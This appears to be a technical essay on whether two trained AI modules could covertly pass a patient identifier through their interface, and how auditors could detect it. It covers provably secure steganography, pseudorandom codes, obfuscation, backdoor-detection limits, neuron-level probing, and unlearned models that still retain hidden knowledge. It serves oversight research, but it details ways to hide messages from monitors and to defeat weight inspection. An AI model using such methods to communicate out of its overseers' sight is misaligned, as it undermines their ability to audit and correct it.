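A third draw would reduce the errors but change the distribution. A digit that has failed once will fail again if it is redrawn, and the most common digit is redrawn most often. With three draws, the share of 5s would fall from 50% to 48.4%, which an auditor with several thousand vectors could detect. If repeats are very rare, as with long messages, extra draws change the distribution very little.

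The sender can repair the errors by adding redundancy. Information theory limits each message to at most 0.19 reliable bits when a quarter of the bits are wrong, so one reliable bit takes at least five messages. The 128-bit identifier would need about 680. The blood-pressure digit has a higher error rate, so an error-correcting code on the received bits would need about 14 digits per reliable bit.

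The counter is also a problem because, unlike the nonce in ordinary encryption, it can't be sent in the open without looking suspicious. Dedić, Itkis and colleagues (2008), in *Upper and Lower Bounds on Black-Box Steganography*, note that hiding the counter in the messages leads back to the original problem. Two modules that keep no memory between patients would have no shared counter. Dedić and colleagues also give a scheme that needs no counter, but it is secure only if the carrier is so varied that the sender almost never draws the same message twice.

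### When the sender can only draw samples

The sender can hide more than one bit in a message by letting F_k return several bits and drawing until all of them match. Hiding w bits takes about 2ʷ draws on average, since each draw matches with probability 1/2ʷ. Ten bits take about 1,000 draws, and twenty take about a million.

Dedić and colleagues proved that no scheme can do much better if the sender knows nothing about the carrier except how varied it is and how to draw from it. To hide w bits in a message, a reliable and secure scheme needs at least about 2ʷ/(2e) draws, where e is about 2.718. For ten bits, the minimum is about 190 draws, and the best scheme they found uses 1,024. Hiding the whole identifier in a single message would take at least 6 × 10³⁷ draws.

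The proof covers two cases. In the first, the sender sends only messages it has drawn. The receiver's decoding rule assigns a hidden string to every sequence of messages. After a few draws, the sender has few sequences to choose from, and most hidden strings can't be decoded from any of them, so the sender has to keep drawing. In the second case, the sender makes up a message it never drew. Dedić and colleagues consider carriers in which the innocent messages are a random-looking subset of all possible messages. If one possible message in a thousand is innocent, a made-up message has at most one chance in a thousand of being innocent, and a warden who can recognise innocent messages will almost certainly catch it.

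An auditor should not rely on this bound, first because it limits the hidden bits per message but not the total. A sender could spread the identifier over thirteen messages of ten bits each with about 13,000 draws, which is little work for a computer. More importantly, the bound applies only to senders that know the carrier through samples alone, such as a person who photographs street scenes and cannot calculate how probable each photograph is. It does not cover a network that produces its own vectors, because the network's weights determine their distribution. Dedić and colleagues conclude that any large improvement must come from assumptions about the carrier, and knowing the exact distribution allows a very large one.

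### Couplings

If the sender knows the carrier distribution, it can assign encrypted bits to messages directly. To hide one encrypted bit in the blood-pressure digit, the sender writes 5 for a 0. For a 1, it flips a coin and writes 4 or 6. An encrypted bit is 0 half the time, so 5 appears half the time and the other two digits appear a quarter of the time each. The receiver always recovers the bit from this one digit, whereas rejection sampling needed about 14 digits.

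The sender can apply the rule from the earlier example to two encrypted bits instead of bits of the identifier. The table shows the probability of each combination of bits and digit.

| Encrypted bits | Digit 4 | Digit 5 | Digit 6 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 00 | 0 | 1/4 | 0 | 1/4 |
| 01 | 0 | 1/4 | 0 | 1/4 |
| 10 | 1/4 | 0 | 0 | 1/4 |
| 11 | 0 | 0 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| Total | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1 |

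A table like this is a coupling, a joint distribution whose row and column totals match two distributions given in advance. Here the row totals make the encrypted bits uniform, and the column totals give the digit its usual distribution. *Perfectly Secure Steganography Using Minimum Entropy Coupling* (Schroeder de Witt, Sokota et al., 2022) proves that a scheme is perfectly secure in Cachin's sense exactly when it comes from a coupling. This follows because any scheme defines a table whose row totals match the distribution of the encrypted bits, and perfect security means that its column totals equal the carrier distribution.

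Many tables have the same totals, and they differ in how much the digit reveals about the bits. Mutual information can be written as

I(X;S) = H(X) + H(S) − H(X,S),

where X is the encrypted string, S is the message sent and H(X,S) is the entropy of the whole table. The totals fix the first two terms, so a scheme carries the most information when the entropy of the table is as low as possible. This is the second theorem of Schroeder de Witt and colleagues, and they call the best table a minimum-entropy coupling.

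In the example, H(X) is 2 bits. The digit's entropy is ½ × 1 + ¼ × 2 + ¼ × 2 = 1.5 bits. The table has four equally likely cells, so its entropy is 2 bits, and the mutual information is 2 + 1.5 − 2 = 1.5 bits. No scheme could carry more, because that is the digit's entire entropy. A 4 or a 6 gives the receiver both bits, and a 5 gives only the first. With one encrypted bit, the mutual information is 1 + 1.5 − 1.5 = 1 bit, so the receiver always recovers that bit. If the sender ignored the two bits and chose the digit at random, the table's entropy would be 3.5 bits and the mutual information would be zero, but the digits would have the same distribution as in the other two schemes.

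Finding the exact minimum for large tables is NP-hard, so a fast method probably doesn't exist. But known algorithms quickly come within one bit of the minimum and keep the totals exact, so a sender who uses them loses some capacity but no security. Samuel Sokota and co-authors extended these algorithms to long messages in 2022. Schroeder de Witt and colleagues then applied the extended method to steganography and tested it on text, speech and images from generative models. The relative entropy was about as small as the computer's rounding errors, while that of three earlier methods was many orders of magnitude larger. The University of Oxford's *New breakthrough enables perfectly secure digital communications* reports an efficiency gain of up to 40% over earlier methods.

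These theorems assume that the string X is uniformly random, which encryption provides. With a one-time pad, the scheme is perfectly secure against any warden. If the sender instead stretches a short key with F_k, as two trained modules would have to, the scheme is secure only against efficient wardens. In either case, an auditor cannot count on a hidden message to distort its carrier.

### Turning natural messages into random strings

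A related question is whether a program can do the reverse, turning natural messages into strings that look uniformly random and then recovering the messages from them. Agrikola, Couteau and colleagues, in *On Pseudorandom Encodings*, call this a pseudorandom encoding and require both steps to be efficient. Unlike encryption, it uses no key, so anyone can decode the strings.

For example, when the table above is read from digit to bits, a 4 becomes 10, a 6 becomes 11, and a 5 becomes 00 or 01 according to a coin flip. The resulting pairs of bits are uniformly random, and each pair maps back to one digit. The coin flip is necessary because a 5 is twice as common as either of the other digits and would otherwise make one pair of bits too frequent.

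Pseudorandom encodings matter for steganography because the hidden message must look random before the sender can place it in a carrier. They also let the sender plausibly deny having hidden anything. Suppose a warden knows the method and extracts and decodes a string from every message. An innocent message yields a truly random string, which also decodes to a natural-looking message. The warden therefore finds a plausible message every time and cannot tell whether anyone hid it there.

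Any distribution that a program can compress perfectly and efficiently has a pseudorandom encoding, since perfectly compressed data has no pattern left. A language model computes the probability of every possible next token (a word or piece of a word), which makes near-perfect compression possible. The difficult cases are distributions that are easy to sample from but whose samples are hard to recognise. For example, a program can easily multiply two random primes, but nobody knows an efficient way to check whether a large number is the product of two primes.

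Agrikola and colleagues showed that a distribution has a pseudorandom encoding exactly when it allows invertible sampling, meaning that a program can take a sample and work out random choices that would have produced it. Whether every distribution that is easy to sample from allows invertible sampling depends on the version of the definition and on unproved assumptions.

| May the encoder flip coins? | Who must find the strings random? | Does an encoding exist for every such distribution? |
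|---|---|---|
| No | Everyone | No, if one-way functions exist |
| No | Efficient tests | No, if the quadratic residuosity assumption holds |
| Yes | Everyone | No, if the learning-with-errors problem is hard enough |
| Yes | Efficient tests | Without a trusted setup, no, if certain stronger one-way functions and proof systems exist; with one, yes, if program obfuscation and one-way functions exist |

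In the first case, the encoder would be a perfect compressor. It would compress the output of a pseudorandom generator to the size of its short key, which is impossible for truly random strings, so anyone could tell the two apart. The second case assumes that nobody can efficiently tell squares from certain non-squares modulo a product of two unknown primes. The third involves learning with errors, the problem of solving many linear equations whose answers contain small errors.

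In the last case, which is the most useful, the negative result relies on extractable one-way functions. Anyone who can produce a valid output of such a function must also know an input that leads to it. This conflicts with invertible sampling, which lets people produce samples without knowing the secrets behind them. The positive result relies on a way of scrambling programs that makes any two that do the same thing indistinguishable. It also requires a trusted party to publish, beforehand, a string containing a program scrambled in this way. The program can use a secret without revealing it, which removes the conflict unless an even stronger kind of extractable function exists.

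These doubts concern the claim that every carrier has such an encoding. They have little practical importance for the hospital, because the three-valued digit already has one, and so does any set of scores whose probabilities someone can write down and compress.

### Codes that survive noise

The encryption in the previous section fails if a single bit of the nonce changes on the way, because the receiver then computes a completely different mask and recovers nonsense. Rounding or added noise between the modules could easily cause such a change.

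Ordinary error-correcting codes add structure that helps the receiver detect or correct errors. A simple code might append a ninth bit that is always the sum of the first eight, so that the receiver can check them. But an auditor can look for the same structure, and strings that always follow this rule do not look random.

In *Pseudorandom Error-Correcting Codes*, Christ and Gunn (2024) constructed codes that avoid this conflict. Any feasible number of encoded strings look like coin flips to anyone without the decoding key, but a receiver who has it can decode the strings even after damage. The codes resemble a common type in which each check involves only a few bits, but the checks are secret and the encoder deliberately adds errors. The receiver uses the key to test whether unusually many checks hold.

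Suppose the receiver has 1,000 independent checks of ten bits each, and one bit in ten has been flipped at random. A check holds if an even number of its bits were flipped, which happens with probability ½ + ½ × 0.8¹⁰, or about 55%. The receiver would expect about 554 checks to hold, compared with 500 for a random string. The count typically varies by about 16 by chance, so the difference is noticeable. Someone without the key would not know which bits to add together.

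The security of these codes depends on the difficulty of the learning-parity-with-noise problem, which is to solve linear equations over single bits when some of the answers are wrong. Christ and Gunn assume either that this problem resists attacks that take far more than polynomial time, or that both it and a second problem, finding a planted pattern in random bits, resist polynomial-time attacks. Their basic code tolerates any fixed proportion of flipped bits below one half. It only signals that a string is encoded, but they extend it to carry longer messages.

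Christ and Gunn designed the codes mainly for watermarks, hidden marks that identify text as AI-generated without changing its quality. They also used them to build the first provably secure steganography that needs no counter and survives errors. An auditor therefore can't rely on a little noise at the interface to remove a hidden message. The sender can add redundancy without making the message look less random, but this leaves fewer bits for content.

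### How much a carrier can hold

A message cannot carry more hidden bits than its entropy. The blood-pressure digit has only 1.5 bits of entropy, so the receiver can learn at most 1.5 bits from it. *Constructing Perfect Steganographic Systems* describes perfectly secure schemes that approach this limit as messages are grouped into longer blocks, provided that each message depends only on a limited number of earlier ones.

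The relevant entropy is what remains given everything the auditor can check. Eight independent scores with sixteen equally likely steps each would have 32 bits of entropy. Real scores have less because they are less evenly spread and depend on one another. The patient's chart lowers the entropy further, since an auditor who has it knows roughly what each score should be. If an honest sender would use no randomness and the auditor can recompute its exact output from the record, only one vector is consistent with honesty. The entropy is then zero, and any hidden message would visibly change the vector.

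Recent schemes for text use almost all of the available entropy. *Efficient Provably Secure Linguistic Steganography via Range Coding* (Yan and Murawaki, 2026) reports 5.93 hidden bits per token with GPT-2, which is 99.98% of the available entropy. At that rate, 128 bits fit into about 22 tokens. In the paper's comparison, earlier methods that also left the distribution unchanged used between 39% and 97%, and the coupling method of Schroeder de Witt and colleagues used 71%.

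GPT-2 dates from 2019 and can carry an unusually large number of hidden bits per token. Pang and Bai (2026), whose scheme in *Provably Secure Steganography Based on List Decoding* also approaches the entropy limit, point out that large language models often assign nearly all the probability to one next token, which leaves little capacity for a hidden message. Speech can carry even less. The speech model that Schroeder de Witt and colleagues tested averaged only 0.35 bits of entropy per step, so hiding 128 bits would take at least 366 steps.

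These figures also depend on the sender knowing the carrier distribution exactly. Pang and Bai require both parties to have the model's full list of next-token probabilities at each step. The guarantee covers only the difference between the model's ordinary output and its output with a hidden message. If the warden expects human writing, the text may still stand out as machine-written.

A sender with an inexact model of the carrier faces a stricter limit. Suppose it wrongly assumes that 4, 5 and 6 are equally common, uses that assumption in a small fraction λ of its vectors, and leaves the rest unaltered. The relative entropy per vector is then about 0.08λ² bits. Halving λ therefore halves the number of hidden messages but divides the evidence in each vector by four.

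Over n vectors, the evidence adds up to 0.08nλ² bits. To keep this below 0.01 bits, so that no test has an advantage above about 6%, the sender can use about 35 vectors out of 10,000. If the total grows a hundredfold to 1,000,000, the sender can use only ten times as many, about 350.

This is the square-root law, which *The square root law of steganographic capacity for Markov covers* (2009) proves for imperfect schemes when each part of the carrier depends only on the part before it and the sender's changes are independent of one another. An earlier paper, *The square root law of steganographic capacity*, extends the idea from collections of messages to a single large one, such as an image, with experiments on three real hiding methods. For perfect schemes, the hidden content can grow in proportion to the number of messages, as Wang and Moulin proved in *Perfectly Secure Steganography* for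 carriers drawn independently from one distribution.

According to the 2009 paper, nobody is likely to build a perfect scheme for complex carriers such as photographs, because their exact distribution is unknown. Generative models have weakened that argument, since a model's output is a complex carrier with known probabilities. The vectors passed between two modules may or may not have a known distribution. A module that adds a known kind of noise to its output can use the exact distribution, but one that imitates another module's vectors has to estimate it.

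The square-root law helps an auditor only if the auditor knows what honest vectors look like. If a sender has hidden information since training, every vector the auditor has recorded comes from Q, and the auditor has no sample of P. A written specification would help, such as a rule that each score must take one of sixteen set values. The auditor could also train a second sender that never sees the identifier and compare the two sets of vectors. But even two honest networks differ if their training starts from different random values, so with enough samples the auditor would almost certainly find a difference and would still have to show that hidden information caused it.

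## Does access to the weights reveal the encoding?

The proofs that an encoding can hide from an auditor assume that the auditor lacks the key. In a trained system, any reusable key is in the modules' weights, which an auditor with white-box access has, so the proofs don't apply. If anything still protects the encoding, it is the difficulty of interpreting the weights. A 128-bit key has no label, and training may have spread it over thousands of weights that also have other functions.

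### Reading the receiver instead of the message

The auditor does not have to find the key, because the receiver applies it to every message. In the simplest case, the hospital's receiver removes the mask and then holds the identifier's 128 bits as 128 activations. Probes trained on the vector score 50%, but the same probes trained on these activations would score 100%.

Probing the receiver for a patient's identifier is more informative than probing the sender. The sender reads the whole patient record, so finding the identifier in its activations doesn't show that it passes the identifier on. The receiver gets only the eight numbers, so if a probe can read a new patient's identifier from the receiver's activations, the identifier must have come through the interface. The test has to use new patients because a probe could match a returning patient's medical scores to an identifier in its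 own training data.

An auditor who doesn't know where the decoding happens has to probe every layer, and some probes will do well by luck. Probing 50 layers for 128 bits takes 6,400 probes, and on 10,000 test records, several of them will probably score above 51.5% even if there is nothing to find. Counting only scores above 52.3% keeps the chance of any false alarm to about 1%, and a cleanly decoded bit would score far higher than that.

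Some evidence suggests that networks represent coded and plain versions of the same content similarly. In *I Can See Everything*, the blogger thezvi quotes Nick Cammarata, a researcher at the interpretability company Goodfire, who found a neuron in a large language model that fired mostly on "pr" but also on strings in Base64, a standard way of writing data as letters and digits. The strings decoded to "pr" words. Base64 has no key, though, so this is only weak evidence of what a receiver would do with an encrypted message.

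### When the decoded value stays out of reach

Probing the receiver fails if the identifier never appears there in a readable form. Each bit might be the XOR of ten activations in different layers, any nine of which look random. A linear probe would then be right 50% of the time. There are about 3 × 10³³ ways to choose ten activations from 10,000, too many to try. An auditor who suspected an exact XOR could still find it by solving linear equations, using slightly more than 10,000 records. If the XOR matched the bit only most of the time, the auditor would have to solve a version of the learning-parity-with-noise problem, whose presumed difficulty Christ and Gunn's codes rely on.

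The receiver also may not need the identifier. It could turn the message directly into a second keyed code and look up returning patients by that code, just as it could by a hash. Probes for the identifier would then find nothing. However, the outcome that the receiver looks up has to reach the prediction eventually, so a probe for "this patient came back last time" might still succeed.

Finally, the decoder may run only on rare inputs. If it runs on one message in a million, a sample of 10,000 messages has a 99% chance of containing none that trigger it, and the probes then have no examples of decoding to train on.

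*Ghost Hunt*, by Harabor, Ye and colleagues, describes a related problem with backdoors, which are changes to a model that make it behave differently when its input contains a particular trigger. The researchers tried to switch off the backdoors in 16 models by pushing the activations in a fixed direction. A direction built from six generic questions worked no better than random ones. A direction built from the trigger worked better, but an ordinary user would not know the trigger. The experiment tested removing backdoors rather than finding them, but as with a hidden encoding, the useful tool depends on an example that the auditor probably lacks.

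### When the sender can only encrypt

If the modules share a key, an auditor could in principle read the messages using either module's weights, because the same key encodes and decodes. Public-key encryption uses one key to encrypt and another to decrypt, and nobody can efficiently compute the decryption key from the encryption key. If the modules used such a scheme, the sender would need only the encryption key, so an auditor who understood every weight in the sender could write new messages but could not read the recorded ones.

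| Scheme | What the sender's weights contain | What the receiver's weights contain |
|---|---|---|
| Shared key | The means to encode and decode | The means to encode and decode |
| Public key | The means to encode only | The means to decode |

An auditor who inspects only the sender may still be able to trace the identifier from the record into the vector. That would show that the vector depends on the identifier, which may be enough for the system to fail the audit. But the sender might be using the identifier only as a source of randomness, in a way that no receiver could undo. The auditor has to examine both modules to determine whether the receiver can recover the identifier. That could be difficult if the modules belong to different companies and only one has agreed to an audit.

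Public-key encryption also needs more space. The usual elliptic-curve design adds a fresh random value to each message, and the number of steps in the best general attack is roughly the square root of the number of possible values. To make this attack as hard as guessing a 128-bit key, the value must be about 256 bits long, but the hospital's vector has only 224 spare bits. If the encrypted identifier takes 128 of those, 96 are left for the random value, and the attack takes about 2⁴⁸ steps, or five minutes at a trillion steps a second. A secure version of this design would not fit into one of the hospital's vectors, although many interfaces are much wider.

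If 256-bit elliptic curves have the weakness that Valsorda suspects, an auditor might be able to recover the decryption key from the sender alone. The weakness would not help an auditor against a shared-key code.

### Holding a program without understanding it

Even an auditor with both modules may be unable to work out what they do if they have been obfuscated. Program obfuscation rewrites a program so that it behaves as before but its inner workings are hard to follow. The computer scientist Or Zamir says in Quanta Magazine's *In Neural Networks, Unbreakable Locks Can Hide Invisible Doors* that an obfuscated program would look like "some long list of crappy lines" that somehow computes the right thing.

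Agrikola and colleagues rely on indistinguishability obfuscation, a precise form of program scrambling, for pseudorandom encodings. If two programs of the same size always give the same output for the same input, no efficient test can tell which of them was obfuscated. Suppose one version of the receiver decodes the identifier and looks up an outcome, while another makes identical predictions without the identifier ever appearing in its computation. After obfuscation, nobody could efficiently tell the two apart, so probing the activations could not reliably expose the decoder. Boaz Barak and co-authors began the study of this kind of obfuscation in 2001, and in 2021 Aayush Jain, Huijia Lin and Amit Sahai showed how to build it from well-studied hardness assumptions.

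Obfuscating the receiver removes only the advantage of inspecting its internals. The auditor can still run it to get a prediction for any vector, and can therefore swap vectors between patients and see whether the predictions change.

### Which functions can an auditor defend?

Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, worked out when someone with full access to a program can detect that it is treating an input specially. They describe a game between an attacker and a defender:

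1. The attacker chooses a distribution of inputs and a function f, from a known class, that answers yes or no to each input.
2. Chance picks one input from the distribution, the trigger.
3. The attacker chooses a second function from the same class. It must give a different answer from f on the trigger, but it may differ from f on at most a fraction ε of inputs.
4. The defender receives either f with an ordinary random input, or the second function with the trigger, and has to say which.

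The defender sees the function's full description and can collect examples of its answers. In the hospital example, f would be a receiver that predicts from the medical concepts alone, and the second function would make an exception for a particular vector. An auditor who won the game would know which vector to investigate, but not what it encodes.

The trigger must be chosen at random, after the attacker has chosen f. Otherwise the attacker could start with a function that already makes an exception for the trigger and remove that exception, leaving nothing for the defender to find.

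If computing power is unlimited, the outcome depends on the class's VC dimension, d, which is the largest number of inputs on which functions in the class can produce every possible pattern of answers. The defender wins almost every time if and only if ε is much smaller than 1/d.

The defender wins by learning a replacement for the suspect function. The defender collects about 1/(5ε) examples of the function's answers, few enough that most batches of that size contain no altered input, and uses them to predict the answer on the suspect input. The defender repeats this with fresh batches, takes a majority vote of the predictions, and raises the alarm if the vote differs from the function's own answer. If d is 1,000 and ε is one in a million, each batch has about 200,000 examples and the defender is wrong in at most about 1.5% of games.

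A rarer exception is therefore easier to catch, whereas with probes it was harder, because the defender in this game is given the suspect input and does not have to find it. But the guarantee is weak for large networks, because their VC dimension can be at least as large as the number of weights. If the VC dimension d is a million, the exception has to affect no more than one input in a billion for the same 1.5%.

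This general method takes exponential time. Efficient defenders do well against some classes and badly against others:

| Class of functions | Can an efficient defender win? | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Any class that an algorithm can efficiently learn from examples | Yes | ε is small enough |
| Decision trees of polynomial size | Yes, in the time it takes to run one tree | ε is small enough and inputs are uniformly random |
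| All circuits of polynomial size | No | One-way functions and indistinguishability obfuscation exist |
| Circuits of polynomial size and logarithmic depth | Unknown | |

Replacing the slow learning algorithm in the voting method with an efficient one proves the first result. The converse is false, since Christiano and colleagues also constructed a class that is easy to defend but hard to learn.

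For circuits, the attacker combines obfuscation with a pseudorandom function, and no efficient defender does noticeably better than chance. This result applies to circuits as a class, so some circuits may hide nothing, and some exceptions may be easy to find.

The unanswered case, circuits of logarithmic depth, is the closest to an ordinary neural network. A network with a fixed number of layers and rounded arithmetic can be rewritten as such a circuit, so a general defence for these circuits would also cover the network. Researchers have reason to think that no efficient algorithm can learn this class of circuits from examples, so a defence would have to work without learning them that way.

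Decision trees illustrate another possible approach. A decision tree applies a series of yes-or-no tests to the input, each depending on the earlier results, until it reaches a leaf that gives the output. The defender counts the tests and flags the tree if there are too many.

Suppose the trigger reaches a leaf after a questions in the original tree and after b in the altered tree. The two paths together fix at most a + b bits of the input. Every input that matches those bits gets different answers from the two trees, so the trees differ on at least 2^−(a+b) of all inputs. If they may differ on at most ε = 2⁻⁴⁰ of inputs, a + b must be at least 40. In a tree with 1,000 leaves, fewer than one random input in a thousand reaches a leaf 20 or more questions deep, so a is almost certainly below 20. The trigger's path in the altered tree must then be more than 20 questions long, and the defender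 catches it.

Christiano and colleagues call this a mechanistic defence because it uses the way the program arrives at its answer. The obvious way to extend it to other programs, looking for parts that behave unusually on the suspect input, can fail, as a counterexample by Thomas Read shows. Read wrote a logical formula whose output differs from that of a simple formula on a single input. On random inputs, every gate receives each possible combination of values at least an eighth of the time. No gate therefore receives an unusual combination on the exceptional input, and an auditor who checked the gates one at a time would miss it.

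### Planted structures and trained ones

These impossibility results concern an attacker who builds the program on purpose. According to Quanta Magazine, researchers have proved, under standard cryptographic assumptions, that an attacker can plant functions that no efficient inspection will detect. In some simple networks, the result holds even when the inspector has all the weights.

A training run has no designer who can choose an obfuscator and apply it. Christiano and colleagues think ordinary training is unlikely to produce anything like their construction. They find it much more plausible that a trained network would be obfuscated in the looser sense that people have trouble reverse-engineering it. This leaves open whether training could produce even a simple cipher.

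The auditor of a trained system may also have more evidence, because a training run normally leaves behind its code and data, and often saved copies of the weights from earlier stages. Someone who plants a structure, by contrast, can destroy the key and the original program. Christiano and colleagues suggest that the training records might be enough to find a trigger despite the obfuscation. In their construction, a defender with the original key could find the trigger easily. For the hospital, saved copies might show when the receiver began to do better on returning patients than on new ones, and which weights changed at that point.

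In another respect, training makes the auditor's task harder. The game requires the attacker's method to work for a trigger picked at random, but training doesn't have to meet this requirement. The voting defence also relies on a newly learned function being more normal than the suspect one. If ordinary training produced the exception, training again on similar data might reproduce it.

### What individual neurons reveal

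In late 2026, several groups reported that trained networks are easier to reverse-engineer than most researchers had believed. Cammarata's *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* argues that most of a language model's neurons make sense as they are. The standard view had been that individual neurons mix unrelated concepts, so an auditor had to train a second model to separate them. The essay estimates that in Qwen3-32B, an open model, roughly 90% of neurons have one main function, another 7% have two related functions, and 2–4% are not yet understood, counting each neuron's positive and negative activations separately. Cammarata calls the argument a working hypothesis and says the percentages depend on the chosen thresholds.

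More systematic supporting evidence comes from *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* by Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026). They switched off the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in a related model each time it ran, and its prediction loss rose by only 2.9%. They also had AI agents write a short description of what each neuron responds to. Another model used these descriptions to tell, with 95% accuracy, whether a passage had made a neuron fire or was random text.

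Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, studied both what makes neurons fire and what they add to a model's output. A neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. A fact usually involved many neurons, but these generally stood for related concepts. This is encouraging for auditors because it means that spreading information out does not by itself make it unreadable. Earlier that year, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that a model's computations can be described about as sparsely with neurons as with features that researchers extract using a second model.

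IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher* reports that Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, thinks the essay defines a single-meaning neuron too loosely and does not significantly change the big picture. According to Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all*, he also worries that knowing part of what each neuron does will not guarantee a complete picture, because neurons act in combination. Read's formula is a small, exact example of this problem.

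Hindustan Times reports that Cammarata now finds one main meaning in about 70% of a sample of 500 neurons from GPT-2 XL, an older model with 307,200 neurons. If the sample is representative, about 92,000 of the model's neurons lack one main meaning, and these matter more than the rest to an auditor looking for a hidden code. A decoder for full AES needs some tens of thousands of simple logical operations, so it could plausibly fit among these neurons.

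Such a decoder might still stand out. The intermediate values of a good cipher look like coin flips, so many of the decoder's neurons would be active about half the time and match no description. Tigges and colleagues found that ordinary neurons have most of their influence when they fire unusually strongly. A large group of neurons that did not fit this pattern would justify a closer look, although a network under pressure to hide the decoder might not contain such an obvious group.

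Most of these findings come from networks under no pressure to hide information. The closest test under such pressure comes from unlearning, which trains a model to forget dangerous material while keeping its other abilities. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, examined public models trained to unlearn knowledge useful in cyberattacks and concluded that most of the unlearning methods appeared to hide the knowledge instead of removing it.

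Infobae's *Anthropic halló que 14 de 23 modelos de IA conservan conocimiento* (2026) reports that the models' accuracy on a standard multiple-choice test had fallen towards chance. Shone and Dunlap then compared the probabilities each model gave to the text of the possible answers. In 14 of the 23 models, the correct answer still ranked first on most of the questions the original model had got right. With the methods that scored best on the standard test, certain neurons fired 20 to 100 times more strongly on cybersecurity text than before, adding noise that disrupted the answer. With some other methods, the model seemed to work out the answer in its middle layers and suppress it at the end.

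In some of Shone and Dunlap's models, restoring a small group of neurons altered by unlearning brought the lost answers back, while restoring randomly chosen neurons did almost nothing. This supports looking inside a model whose outputs appear clean. But unlearning trained these models only to fail a test, without also training them to confuse someone reading their neurons. Shone and Dunlap could also compare each model with the original from before the unlearning. The hospital's two modules were trained together from the start, so their auditor may have no clean original for comparison.

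## Could training produce such an encoding?

Nobody designs the messages that two trained modules exchange, so a hidden encoding would have to come from training. The network would have to be able to represent a cipher, which is easy. Training would also have to find the cipher, which is much harder, and the training objective would have to reward encryption, which most objectives don't.

### Ciphers fit inside networks

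A network with a single layer of weights cannot compute XOR, but one hidden layer is enough. The usual kind of neuron passes on its input if the input is positive and outputs 0 otherwise. If one such neuron receives a − b and another receives b − a, where a and b are bits, their outputs add up to 1 when the bits differ and 0 when they match, which is a XOR b. A receiver could therefore remove a 128-bit mask with 256 neurons.

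Computing the mask takes a larger network, but size is not a serious obstacle. *Provable limitations of deep learning* (Abbe and Sandon, 2018) cites the general result that a network of size about T² can compute any yes-or-no function that a computer can compute in T steps. Abbe and Sandon add that someone who knows the function could set the weights to compute it before training starts. Whether training can find a function is therefore a meaningful question only if the weights start at random or the function is an unknown member of a large family.

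### Why gradient descent fails on long parities

Networks usually learn by gradient descent. At each step, the training program calculates the gradient, which is the rate at which the average error changes as each weight changes. The program then moves every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error. This works when a network that is partly right makes fewer errors than one that is entirely wrong.

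A network gains no accuracy from learning only part of a parity. The parity of a set of bits is their XOR, which is 1 if an odd number of them are 1. Suppose the target is the parity of an unknown subset of 30 bits out of 60 random bits. A network that computes the parity of 29 of those 30 is right exactly half the time, because the missing bit is equally likely to be 0 or 1. More generally, any two different parities agree on exactly half of all inputs, so they are uncorrelated.

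Shalev-Shwartz, Shamir and Shammah (2017), in *Failures of Gradient-Based Deep Learning*, worked out how much the gradient can depend on the target. Let p(x) be the network's output for an input x, and let h(x) be the target, written as +1 or −1. If the error is ½(p(x) − h(x))², then its gradient with respect to one weight is

E[(p(x) − h(x)) g(x)],

where g(x) is the rate at which the output changes with that weight. The target affects only the term E[h(x)g(x)], which is the correlation between h and g. A single function g cannot correlate strongly with many targets that are uncorrelated with one another, because the squares of all those correlations add up to at most E[g(x)²]. In a family of M such targets, the average square is therefore at most E[g(x)²]/M. Adding this up over all the weights gives

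variance of the gradient across targets ≤ G²/M,

where G² is the sum of E[g(x)²] over the weights and measures how sensitive the output is to them.

There are 2⁶⁰ parities on 60 bits, so the part of the gradient that depends on the target is typically at most G/2³⁰, or about 10⁻⁹ of G. In practice, the gradient is estimated from a batch of B examples, with a random error of roughly G/√B. Reducing that error to G/2³⁰ would take a batch of about 10¹⁸ examples. A deeper or wider network would not help, because the bound holds for every architecture. When Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues trained a network large enough to represent every parity, it did no better than guessing once the inputs reached about 30 bits.

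Abbe and Sandon showed the same failure with images. They coloured each square of a 13 × 13 grid black with probability one half and trained a network on 1,000 such images to tell whether the number of black squares was odd or even. The network learned the training images but did no better than guessing on new ones.

Slightly more than 60 examples are enough to identify a 60-bit parity by solving linear equations. This works because it combines individual examples exactly, whereas gradient descent misses the parity because it relies on averages. Computer scientists call learning from averages statistical-query learning. The algorithm never examines an individual example and can only obtain the average of a chosen quantity over the data, with a small error. No algorithm of this kind can learn parities efficiently.

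### Starting weights that contain an algorithm

Abbe and Sandon (2020), in *Poly-time universality and limitations of deep learning*, proved a broader limit and an exception to it. The limit depends on cross-predictability, the average squared correlation between two targets drawn at random from the same family. If cross-predictability shrinks faster than the inverse of any polynomial in the input length, large-batch gradient descent with slightly noisy gradients cannot learn the family efficiently from any starting weights.

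The exception concerns training on one example at a time. Abbe and Sandon constructed starting weights from which a network can learn anything that some efficient algorithm can learn from examples, including parities. These weights do not depend on the target, and they make the training updates carry out the steps of that algorithm, even with some noise.

A general proof that neural networks cannot learn parities is therefore impossible. But engineers normally start from random weights, which do not contain such an algorithm. Abbe and Sandon conjecture that training from random weights fails whenever the target has almost no correlation with the functions that random networks compute.

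Even the special starting weights would not help a network learn F_k, the pseudorandom function that generates the masks, because no efficient algorithm can learn it from examples. If the hospital's sender already masked identifiers with F_k and only the receiver had to learn the code, the receiver would learn from the same pairs as a probe and fail as a probe does. The sender and receiver would therefore have to develop the cipher together.

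### Modules can settle on an easier code

These theorems are about learning a target that someone else has chosen. A sender and receiver have more freedom because they can use any code they share. If both modules receive a fresh random key with every message, the sender can XOR each message bit with one key bit, so each output is a parity of only two bits.

The 128 message bits and 128 key bits form 32,640 possible pairs. With M = 32,640, the bound allows a signal of up to G/180, which a batch of some 30,000 examples could detect. But there are about 2.8 × 10¹⁷ ways to choose ten of the same 256 bits, so the signal for a ten-bit parity is at most 2 × 10⁻⁹ of G, almost as weak as for the 60-bit parities.

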